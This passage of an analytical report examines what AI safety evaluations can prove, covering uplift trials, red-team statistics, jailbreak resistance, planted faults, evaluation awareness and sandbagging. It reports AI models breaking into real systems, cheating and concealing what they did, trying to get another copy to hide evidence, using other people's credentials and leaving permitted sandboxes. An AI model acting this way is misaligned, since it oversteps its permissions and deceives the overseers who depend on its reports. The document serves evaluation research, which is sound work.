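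Anthropic's policy compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's headline conclusion uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the factor that matters for the policy could be below 1.9. The index may also exaggerate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check.

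METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is very uncertain about this figure and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. For the policy, however, it is enough that the link to AI is plausible.

On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the 10 November version of Anthropic's filing treated the threshold as already reached. The policy covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic did not have to wait for the interval to move entirely above 2. This suits a threshold meant as a warning, because statistical proof might come only after several more models.

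### Trials that measure help to people

If tests of a model alone cannot rule out a dangerous capability, researchers can measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices did biology laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome.

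The trial is more relevant to the danger than a quiz, because it measured what people achieved in a laboratory. It is also good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But a trial of this size can easily miss a smaller effect. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and 10% of novices would succeed without AI. If AI doubled that to 20%, the trial would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. AI would have to raise the success rate to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

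The result also depends on how well the novices used the models. Someone who asks vague questions may get little help from a model that could have given much more, which is the elicitation problem again. A trial with novices cannot measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who may need help with different steps.

The trial is a useful baseline for 2026 models, but it does not rule out dangerous capabilities in them. Applying its conclusion to these models means assuming that they help novices no more than the older ones did, which is what a new trial would test. Such trials take months, so developers will often have newer models by the time the results appear.

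Uplift is also hard to measure in software work. By early 2026, METR had found its earlier method less reliable and was considering surveys and data from ordinary work instead.

### What surveys and forecasts can add

Surveys are much faster than trials, but the answers can be far from the quantity that matters. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

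Individuals could in principle see a twelvefold gain while their company progresses only twice as fast. People may use AI most on tasks that were not holding the research back, and experiments still have to wait for computers however quickly someone writes the code. But we can't tell from the polls which explanation is correct, or how much of the twelvefold figure is exaggeration.

Records of work are less subjective. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used several economic models to convert this into an increase in a researcher's total output, and all of them gave a factor of more than two. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. It also depends on how much extra code contributes to research. If output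 grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double output, but if it grew with the fourth root, output would be 1.7 times as high. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Experts can forecast future progress, which test results cannot show, but some of their forecasts have been wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was more accurate in early 2025, when he told the publication Transformer that arguments from inability would fail over the next year. About a year later, Opus 4.6 reached the limits of Anthropic's tests, although METR still accepted an inability argument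 for that model in May 2026.

A few forecasts aren't enough to judge how accurate experts are in general, but they do show that a developer should not treat a low expert forecast as an upper limit. Developers would do better to use forecasts to decide when to prepare new tests and safeguards, since preparing too early does much less harm than not having them when they are needed.

### Outside assessors

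Outside assessors can combine many kinds of evidence without relying entirely on a company's own account. In its work with Anthropic, METR could compare interviews with internal benchmark results, spending on AI agents and records of research progress, although Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data. METR takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

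Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that the public has a much weaker basis for judging the result, although METR could share its highest-level conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

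This is a legitimate concern, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. A second group with access to the unredacted report could check METR's conclusion without making the details public.

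We also can't judge the depth of a review by how much the company redacted. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a review to which Anthropic made no redactions, although it had the right to veto publication. But the three METR researchers had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the heavily redacted assessment rested on far more evidence.

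### Arguments from safeguards

When a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable of causing harm, it can argue instead that its safeguards will prevent the harm. It might, for example, train the model to refuse dangerous requests or have a second model monitor it. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work against people who try to get around them, and possibly against the model itself.

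Transformer describes several ways to test this. AIR-Bench checks whether models refuse dangerous requests. Control evaluations assume that the model is trying to defeat the safety measures, and human testers propose strategies it might use. Shlegeris, whose organisation develops such tests, compares them to the precautions a bank takes against dishonest tellers. A bank does not have to prove that every teller is honest if its procedures would stop a theft.

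The main advantage of this approach over a rule-out is that it still works when a model is very capable. But it has a similar gap, since the developer must assume that testers attacked the safeguards as skilfully as real adversaries would. In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that such evaluations were still rudimentary and that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on them. Better safeguards may have helped since then, but a developer has to show that they do for each model and each kind of harm.

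### Will any current benchmark support a rule-out in mid-2027?

In early 2026, Chan forecast that if AI progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

Developments since then mostly support Chan. AISI can no longer use its 32-step range to show that the best model is incapable of long attacks, and Anthropic no longer claims to be below its threshold for AI research. The remaining tests may not stay useful for long. If time horizons keep doubling at the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimated, they will be about four times as long by the end of June 2027 as in November 2026.

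The tasks must be hard enough that the tested model fails, but easy enough that any model with the dangerous capability can pass. As models approach the dangerous level, fewer tasks meet both requirements. Suppose that a model is one unit below the dangerous level on the success curve's scale, and that the tasks lie halfway between the two. The model would solve 38% of the tasks, and a model at the dangerous level would solve 62%. Fifty independent tasks would distinguish them with an error rate of about 4% in each direction. But testers would first have to know where the dangerous level lies on the scale, and nobody has established that for real harms.

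Chan estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour benchmark tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models may already be able to pass the benchmark by the time it is ready.

Even so, the forecast is very broad, and one good counterexample would refute it. METR's tests of research judgement from November 2026 come close to one, because the models' poor results are evidence that they could not fully automate AI research. But the results do not rule out that the models could greatly accelerate it. People also had to judge the models' work, so the tests are not quite a benchmark with a fixed scoring rule.

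Chan's forecast will therefore probably hold for cyber attacks and for the acceleration of AI research, where models have already passed or nearly passed the main tests. It is less certain for full automation, because models could still fail at research judgement in mid-2027. In biology, written tests had lost much of their value by late 2024, but a harder test of practical laboratory help might still support ruling out a dangerous capability if the leading models clearly failed it.

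## What it means when red-teaming finds nothing

When red-teaming finds nothing, developers use that result to argue that a model's safeguards hold up against skilled attackers, or that the model has no harmful tendencies of its own.

Red-teaming might find nothing because the model has no fault, because the search was too weak, or because the fault doesn't show during testing. The result looks the same in each case, so testers also need to know how sensitive their search was.

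### A thousand attempts without a failure

Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 independent attempts to get harmful help from a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n failed attempts is close to 3/n. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that received a million such requests would still give about 3,000 harmful answers.

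Red-teamers often write many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1%.

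What testers count also matters. For Anthropic's Claude 2, they sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts where at least one answer was worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a fair estimate of the share of troublesome prompts, between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the count of prompts doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

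The rule of three applies only to attempts like the ones testers made. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The sets therefore do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could show whether they do.

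### Attackers adapt

Attackers choose their requests rather than drawing them at random. Suppose one request in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 random requests would find no failures 99% of the time. An attacker who keeps adjusting the request may still find the weakness, then use it again and share it with others. The upper limit from the rule of three is therefore a poor measure of how safe the model is from a determined attacker.

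Tests that use a single prompt leave out this kind of pressure. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to the model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. The rate against Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. The rate fell for three Amazon models, so testers can't estimate one rate by multiplying the other by a fixed number. With only about 97 conversations per model, many of the rates are uncertain by several points, but chance cannot explain a rise of 55 points.

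Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) makes recommendations for such tests and warns that a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). According to Business Standard, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's replies, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This is much stricter than judging a single reply, since a model with an independent 1% chance of failing on each message would fail about 10% of ten-message conversations, even if the user applied no extra pressure.

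Anthropic also criticises the use of refusal rates. If the scoring rule counts only harmful answers, red-teaming would find no fault in a model that refuses every question about suicide, even though that model would fail a person in crisis who needed support. Automated graders can also miss faults, for example by rating an answer as safe because it contains a warning, although it also contains dangerous information.

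### How sensitivity changes the conclusion

Red-teaming's sensitivity to a hidden fault is the probability that the fault shows during testing multiplied by the probability that the testers notice it when it does. If only a third of the important faults would show, and the testers would notice 90% of those, the sensitivity is 30%.

Suppose that before the search we think a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault. A search with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of them and clears the other 910 models, 10 of which (1.1%) are faulty. A search with 30% sensitivity clears 970 models, 70 of which (7.2%) are faulty.

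| Sensitivity of the search | Chance of a fault after an empty search, if it was 10% before | If it was 50% before | If it was 95% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 16% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9% | 66% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 29% | 88% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 41% | 93% |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Repeating a weak search helps if it misses faults at random. If ten independent searches with 30% sensitivity all find nothing, a 10% chance that the model has a fault falls to about 0.3%. But if 70% of faults never show in this kind of test, the tenth search will miss the same ones as the first, so the chance will fall to about 7% after the first search and stay there.

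Searches by well-funded laboratories can miss faults, though the evidence here is only two cases that developers documented themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and it disclosed three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case there while gathering material for METR. The scan therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents. During limited, monitored use of an internal model, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had seen.

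### Kaur's limits on what red-teaming can prove

Kaur gives a more general formula, which allows for red-teamers who sometimes get harmful output even from an acceptably safe model. Let q₁ be the chance that one search finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. After n independent searches that find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

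[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one empty search divides the odds by nine. If both are 90%, an empty search leaves the odds unchanged, because the search is equally likely to succeed against either model. So a red team's high success rate elsewhere is not enough to make an empty search reassuring.

If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial in this formula because they are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

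For a fixed list of prompts, Kaur compares an unsafe model with one that gives harmful answers half as often. The table shows this comparison for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Harmful answers from the unsafe model | Effect of 520 clean prompts on the odds that the model is unsafe | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Divided by 14 | 458 |
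| 1 in 1,000 | Divided by 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Divided by 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Divided by 1.003 | 460,514 |

Current test sets can thus provide strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Kaur assumes that 100,000 prompts is the most anyone could feasibly run, so the test in the last row is infeasible. These results depend on the assumed harm rates and the choice of comparison. If the alternative were a model that never gave harmful answers, testers would need about half as many prompts. The last row would still require around 230,000, so the conclusion for very rare harms holds.

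According to the same analysis, benchmarks can be informative even when they find no failures. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, we would expect about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so finding none is surprising and provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. A failure that testers can reproduce still proves that the model can give a harmful answer, however many other prompts produce none.

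### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to defeat them. AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But the time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

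Suppose these times are averages and an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour. A two-hour search would almost certainly find a weakness in the older model, but it would miss one in the newer model about 75% of the time. If a developer kept using two-hour searches, its older model would fail and its newer model would probably pass, even though a patient attacker could find a weakness in both.

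Because AISI had found a weakness every time, a tester should start with a high estimate that the next system has one too. If that estimate is 95% and the search has a 90% chance of finding an existing weakness, finding nothing still leaves a 66% chance that the system has one. The tester could sensibly conclude that the safeguards withstood a certain amount of expert work. That is useful to know because many attackers will give up sooner than AISI's experts.

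A strong result for one kind of harm also doesn't carry over to others. Davies reports that it took five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how long an expert would need to break the models of late 2026.

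Time alone is a rough measure of how thoroughly a red team has searched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that outcomes depend on who is in the red team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model. Two teams could spend seven hours each on the same model and reach different results.

### Planting faults to test the search

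Testers can measure a search's sensitivity directly by training a fault into a model and asking auditors to find it. AI researchers call such a model a model organism. Kaur treats it as a positive control, a case where a working search should find something. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons among scans of ordinary bags. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build model organisms but almost never report how often their searches catch them.

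*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, tested whether the company's audits can catch models trained to sabotage it openly, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*. An open saboteur should be easier to catch than one that hides, so catching one is only a minimum standard. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also includes exercises with model organisms in its evidence.

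Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe a blind exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did considerably better than a team that was denied access to the data. Whether auditors find a fault can therefore depend on what they are allowed to see, and a detection rate measured with full access does not apply to an outside tester who can only send the model messages.

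Seth and Sankarapu also cite results for linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic test scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But the false alarms would be a burden in daily use. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught.

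A test with only a few planted faults gives a rough estimate of sensitivity. If auditors catch nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With a 10% prior chance of a real fault, the chance that one remains after a search that finds nothing would be between almost zero and 5%. Catching 45 of 50 planted faults would narrow that range to between about 0.4% and 2.4%.

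The larger uncertainty is whether natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Researchers plant faults they can describe and know how to train into a model, while the most worrying fault may be one that nobody has thought of. Auditors who know they are in an exercise may also search harder than usual. The share of planted faults that auditors find is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of how many natural faults they would find, although a low share is clear evidence that the search is too weak.

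Developers can also compare two ways of searching for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards. The company wanted the system to match the combined findings of the bounty's participants, and declared the goal met in October 2026. The comparison shows how well the system performs relative to people, but both may miss the same weaknesses.

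The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose that human testers find 30 weaknesses and a program finds 40, with 20 in common. The program found two-thirds of the weaknesses that the testers found. If it also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are about 60 in total. The two searches found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy ones.

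### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can reduce sensitivity even when red-teamers are skilled and have plenty of time. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, red-teamers will miss faults in those tests that appear in ordinary use. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, similarly reduces the sensitivity of capability tests. If a model could hide a fault from every test, sensitivity would be zero, and finding nothing would not change our estimate of how likely the fault is.

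The evidence so far does not show that models always look better when they are aware of being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For example, it might take an exercise for a test of skill and push past a warning it would otherwise respect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

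*Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports a similar observation from Oscar O'Rahilly of Anthropic, who said that Claude may keep to its limits better when it takes a situation to be real. Both findings are reassuring about ordinary rule-breaking. They are much weaker evidence about a model with a reason to conceal something, because such a model could be rare or behave differently only in a few high-stakes situations.

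Siren, a test O'Rahilly helped to develop, gives models routine tasks in simulated computer environments with deliberately weakened barriers and something tempting outside. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models went or looked outside the permitted area, or tried to, 21% to 32% of the time across more than 1,700 scenarios. When the instructions described the area and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A team that always stated the rules would have found very little, and its result would be valid only for users who write equally careful instructions.

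Testers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested from what it writes, so the proportion of transcripts that mention a test is a minimum estimate of how often the model is aware. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one set of audits from transcripts without such mentions, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

More realistic tests should help. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. When a task involves tools, a second model simulates their responses, though mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. OpenAI also gives auditor agents a large amount of compute to search for rare failures, and lets them change the task after seeing how the model responds. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. OpenAI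 has to keep improving the test environments because newer models may recognize tests that earlier models did not.

### When fewer faults could be worse news

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by the model's visible misbehaviour, which included cheating and concealing what it had done. OpenAI had detected and reported these problems, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could be more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

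Finding a visible fault acts as an accidental positive control because it shows that the search can detect something. When visible faults disappear, testers lose that check. Either better training or better concealment would produce a clean record, so testers cannot tell from the record alone which has happened. METR has specific reasons to worry about concealment. Sol reasoned about its test environment, and the incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence.

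Siren shows how the problem could arise. ETV Bharat reports rates of 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models, and Anthropic thinks additional training explains much of the improvement. That training may have taught the models to respect limits in general, or mainly in situations that resemble the training. Testing the models in unfamiliar settings and closely monitoring real use could help distinguish between these explanations.

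METR also supports OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them, and the developer would then see fewer warnings.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 is more confident. It argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning serious harmful tendencies that run through a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely in the models it covers. The argument combines experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each source alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

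Combining tests of new models with experience of earlier ones can justify the stronger conclusion if the errors in the two sources are independent. Two independent sources that each divide the odds by five together divide them by 25. But if the earlier models also recognised their tests and behaved well for that reason, the two sources would share a weakness, and the second would add much less. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic thinks.

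In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist raised the same difficulty about the system card for Claude 4, asking whether the card would have looked much the same if the model were deceptive. The blogger strongly doubted that Claude 4 was deceptive, but said that very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the card. In Kaur's formula, this means that q₁ and q₀ may be almost equal for a model that hides its faults. Answering the objection would require measuring a difference between them, for example by using planted faults.

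### What laws ask testers to show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide. They studied 21 instruments, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and Singapore's AI Verify, and compared the access needed to check each one's claims with the access outside evaluators normally had in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the audit gap, and they found one in all seven of their main cases. Singapore's framework came closest to having none, because many of its claims concern specific properties that testers can check from a model's outputs.

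In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or put limits on its bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during the test leaves the same record as one that never had it. This holds if the concealment is perfect. An imperfect concealer will sometimes slip, so a long and varied search that finds nothing should somewhat lower our estimate of the probability that the model has a hidden objective, even though it cannot verify that there is none.

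The 21 ratings deserve some caution because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the instruments against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Access has also improved in places. METR had written that ordinary pre-release tests could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, but the arrangement is voluntary and covers one company.

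Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers also give outside evaluators evidence from inside the model, including linear probes, experiments that disable parts of the network, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They concede that these methods are immature and could give regulators the same false confidence in a more technical form. If trials fail to make the evidence reproducible, they would rather have laws require narrower claims than accept a weak substitute.

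In the meantime, regulators could ask for the simpler reporting that Kaur proposes. Every report of a search that found nothing would state what counted as one trial, how many trials were run, and how often the same search found harm in a model known to have the fault being tested for. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave even the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials.

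## Complacency when failures are rare

People who have found no failures for months may look less carefully than they did at the start, which would make their search less sensitive. Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in aviation, medicine and security screening, so the evidence about AI testers is mostly indirect.

### What sets complacency apart

Complacency means checking a system too little because it has seldom failed. Tired people also miss things, but because they lack rest. Even rested people become less attentive during a long watch. In a 1948 study by Mackworth, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Shorter watches help with this decline, but they don't help someone who barely looks at a display,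 even at the start of a shift, because it has never shown a fault.

Trusting a machine is complacent only if the trust is unjustified. When failures are very unlikely and do little harm, it makes sense to check rarely. Loss of skill is a separate problem, because people whose skills have decayed may check often enough and still not recognise a fault.

### Monitoring automation

The best-known experiment on complacency used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use it for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of them, and the participants had to notice the rest. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions,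 either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. Tiredness can't easily explain the difference, because both groups worked for the same time. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. People with several tasks seem to have turned their attention to the ones that constantly needed it.

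The result doesn't perfectly fit the usual definition of complacency. Some of the people with constant automation had a routine that missed many malfunctions, so they had little reason to think it seldom failed. The routine's predictability may have mattered more than how often it failed.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the wider literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that handing control back to the operator from time to time does help. An AI tester who relies on an automated grader while doing other work is in a similar position to the people in the simulator, although the size of the effect may be quite different.

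### Searching for rare targets

People also miss rare things when they search without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people in some laboratory studies missed 40% or more of the targets when at most a tenth of the trials contained one.

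The task differs from Mackworth's. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. People who miss a target in an X-ray have therefore had the chance to see it.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test cases into radiologists' ordinary screening work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half contained cancer, they missed 12%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for US airport screeners and for drivers, who miss a larger share of road hazards when hazards become rare.

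The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, such as having two people search together or forcing them to answer more slowly. Only adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers helped them find more rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did.

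Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Searchers may give up too soon, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes the second explanation as current theory, under which people detect only the most obvious or typical targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects the idea that people simply stop too early when searching moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame lapses of attention. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. These explanations can all be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. For example, telling people to report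 anything suspicious won't help much if they weren't paying attention to the picture.

### When does a miss show complacency?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything all the time, so even the best monitor will miss some failures. Suppose a warning stays on the screen for 10 seconds and the operator's other work makes it best to look every 20 seconds. An operator who follows that schedule will miss half the warnings. To show complacency, researchers have to measure how often people check and compare it with how often they should.

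A similar problem affects searches for rare targets. Suppose images vary in how suspicious they look, and those with a target look two standard deviations more suspicious on average. The searcher raises the alarm when an image's suspiciousness exceeds some cut-off. The table shows the results for 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a target.

| Searcher's cut-off | Targets missed | False alarms | Total errors |
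|---|---|---|---|
| The best one if half the images had targets | 16 | About 1,570 | About 1,590 |
| The one with the fewest errors at 1% prevalence | 90 | About 5 | About 95 |

A searcher who wanted to make as few errors as possible would be right to miss 90% of the targets. If missing a target were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower cut-off would be best, and missing 90% would be a serious failure. We can therefore learn little from a miss rate about whether people are careful enough unless we know how bad each kind of error is.

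This may also explain an apparent conflict in the medical evidence. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of abnormalities between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on how well radiologists could tell normal images from abnormal ones. Their measure covered all possible cut-offs, so it would not show a change in the cut-off the radiologists chose. A prevalence of 2% may also have been too high to produce the effect.

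The 1993 flight experiment does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection on its own, because it mainly measured how many failures people detected. People with variable automation detected more, so better detection was possible, but the experiment doesn't show that it was worth the attention it took from the other tasks.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer to meeting Moray and Inagaki's standard. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid, and the researchers recorded which measurements people looked at before accepting the aid's diagnosis. On average, people checked less than they needed to confirm the diagnosis, and those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more. But full confirmation is a stricter standard than Moray and Inagaki's, because the best strategy may be to skip some checks if they take time and the aid is nearly always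 right.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made the more basic complaint that "complacency" names an outcome without explaining it. If investigators infer that a pilot was complacent from a missed failure, they can't then use complacency to explain the miss. Records of what people checked avoid this circular reasoning because researchers can measure checking separately from misses. The measure of mind wandering that Dewis and colleagues used also avoids it, although mind wandering is not quite the same as a habit of checking too little.

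A theory of how complacency arises would be a fuller answer. The connectionist model, a computer simulation of how people learn to work with automation, reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the benefit of variable reliability. This shows that ordinary learning could produce the effect, but the evidence would be stronger if the model had predicted new results instead of reproducing known ones.

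### Planted threats and covert tests

Airports can't measure how well screeners find real bombs, because screeners almost never see one. Many airports therefore test screeners by adding images of weapons to the scans of bags. When the screener responds or lets the bag through, the scanner's software shows that the threat was fake and records the result.

As with faults planted in AI models, a few dozen images give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. Planting threats also changes the screener's task. If the software adds a weapon to one bag in a hundred, the screener works at a prevalence of about 1%, however rare real weapons are. This may well keep screeners more alert, but the measured detection rate applies to screening with planted threats and to weapons like those in the software's library.

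Covert tests are more realistic because investigators carry mock weapons or explosives through the checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that US screeners had missed these items in 67 of 70 tests. The failure rate of about 95% is alarming even with so few tests, since the 95% confidence interval is roughly 88% to 99%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions this rate as an example of the difficulty baggage screeners have with rare targets.

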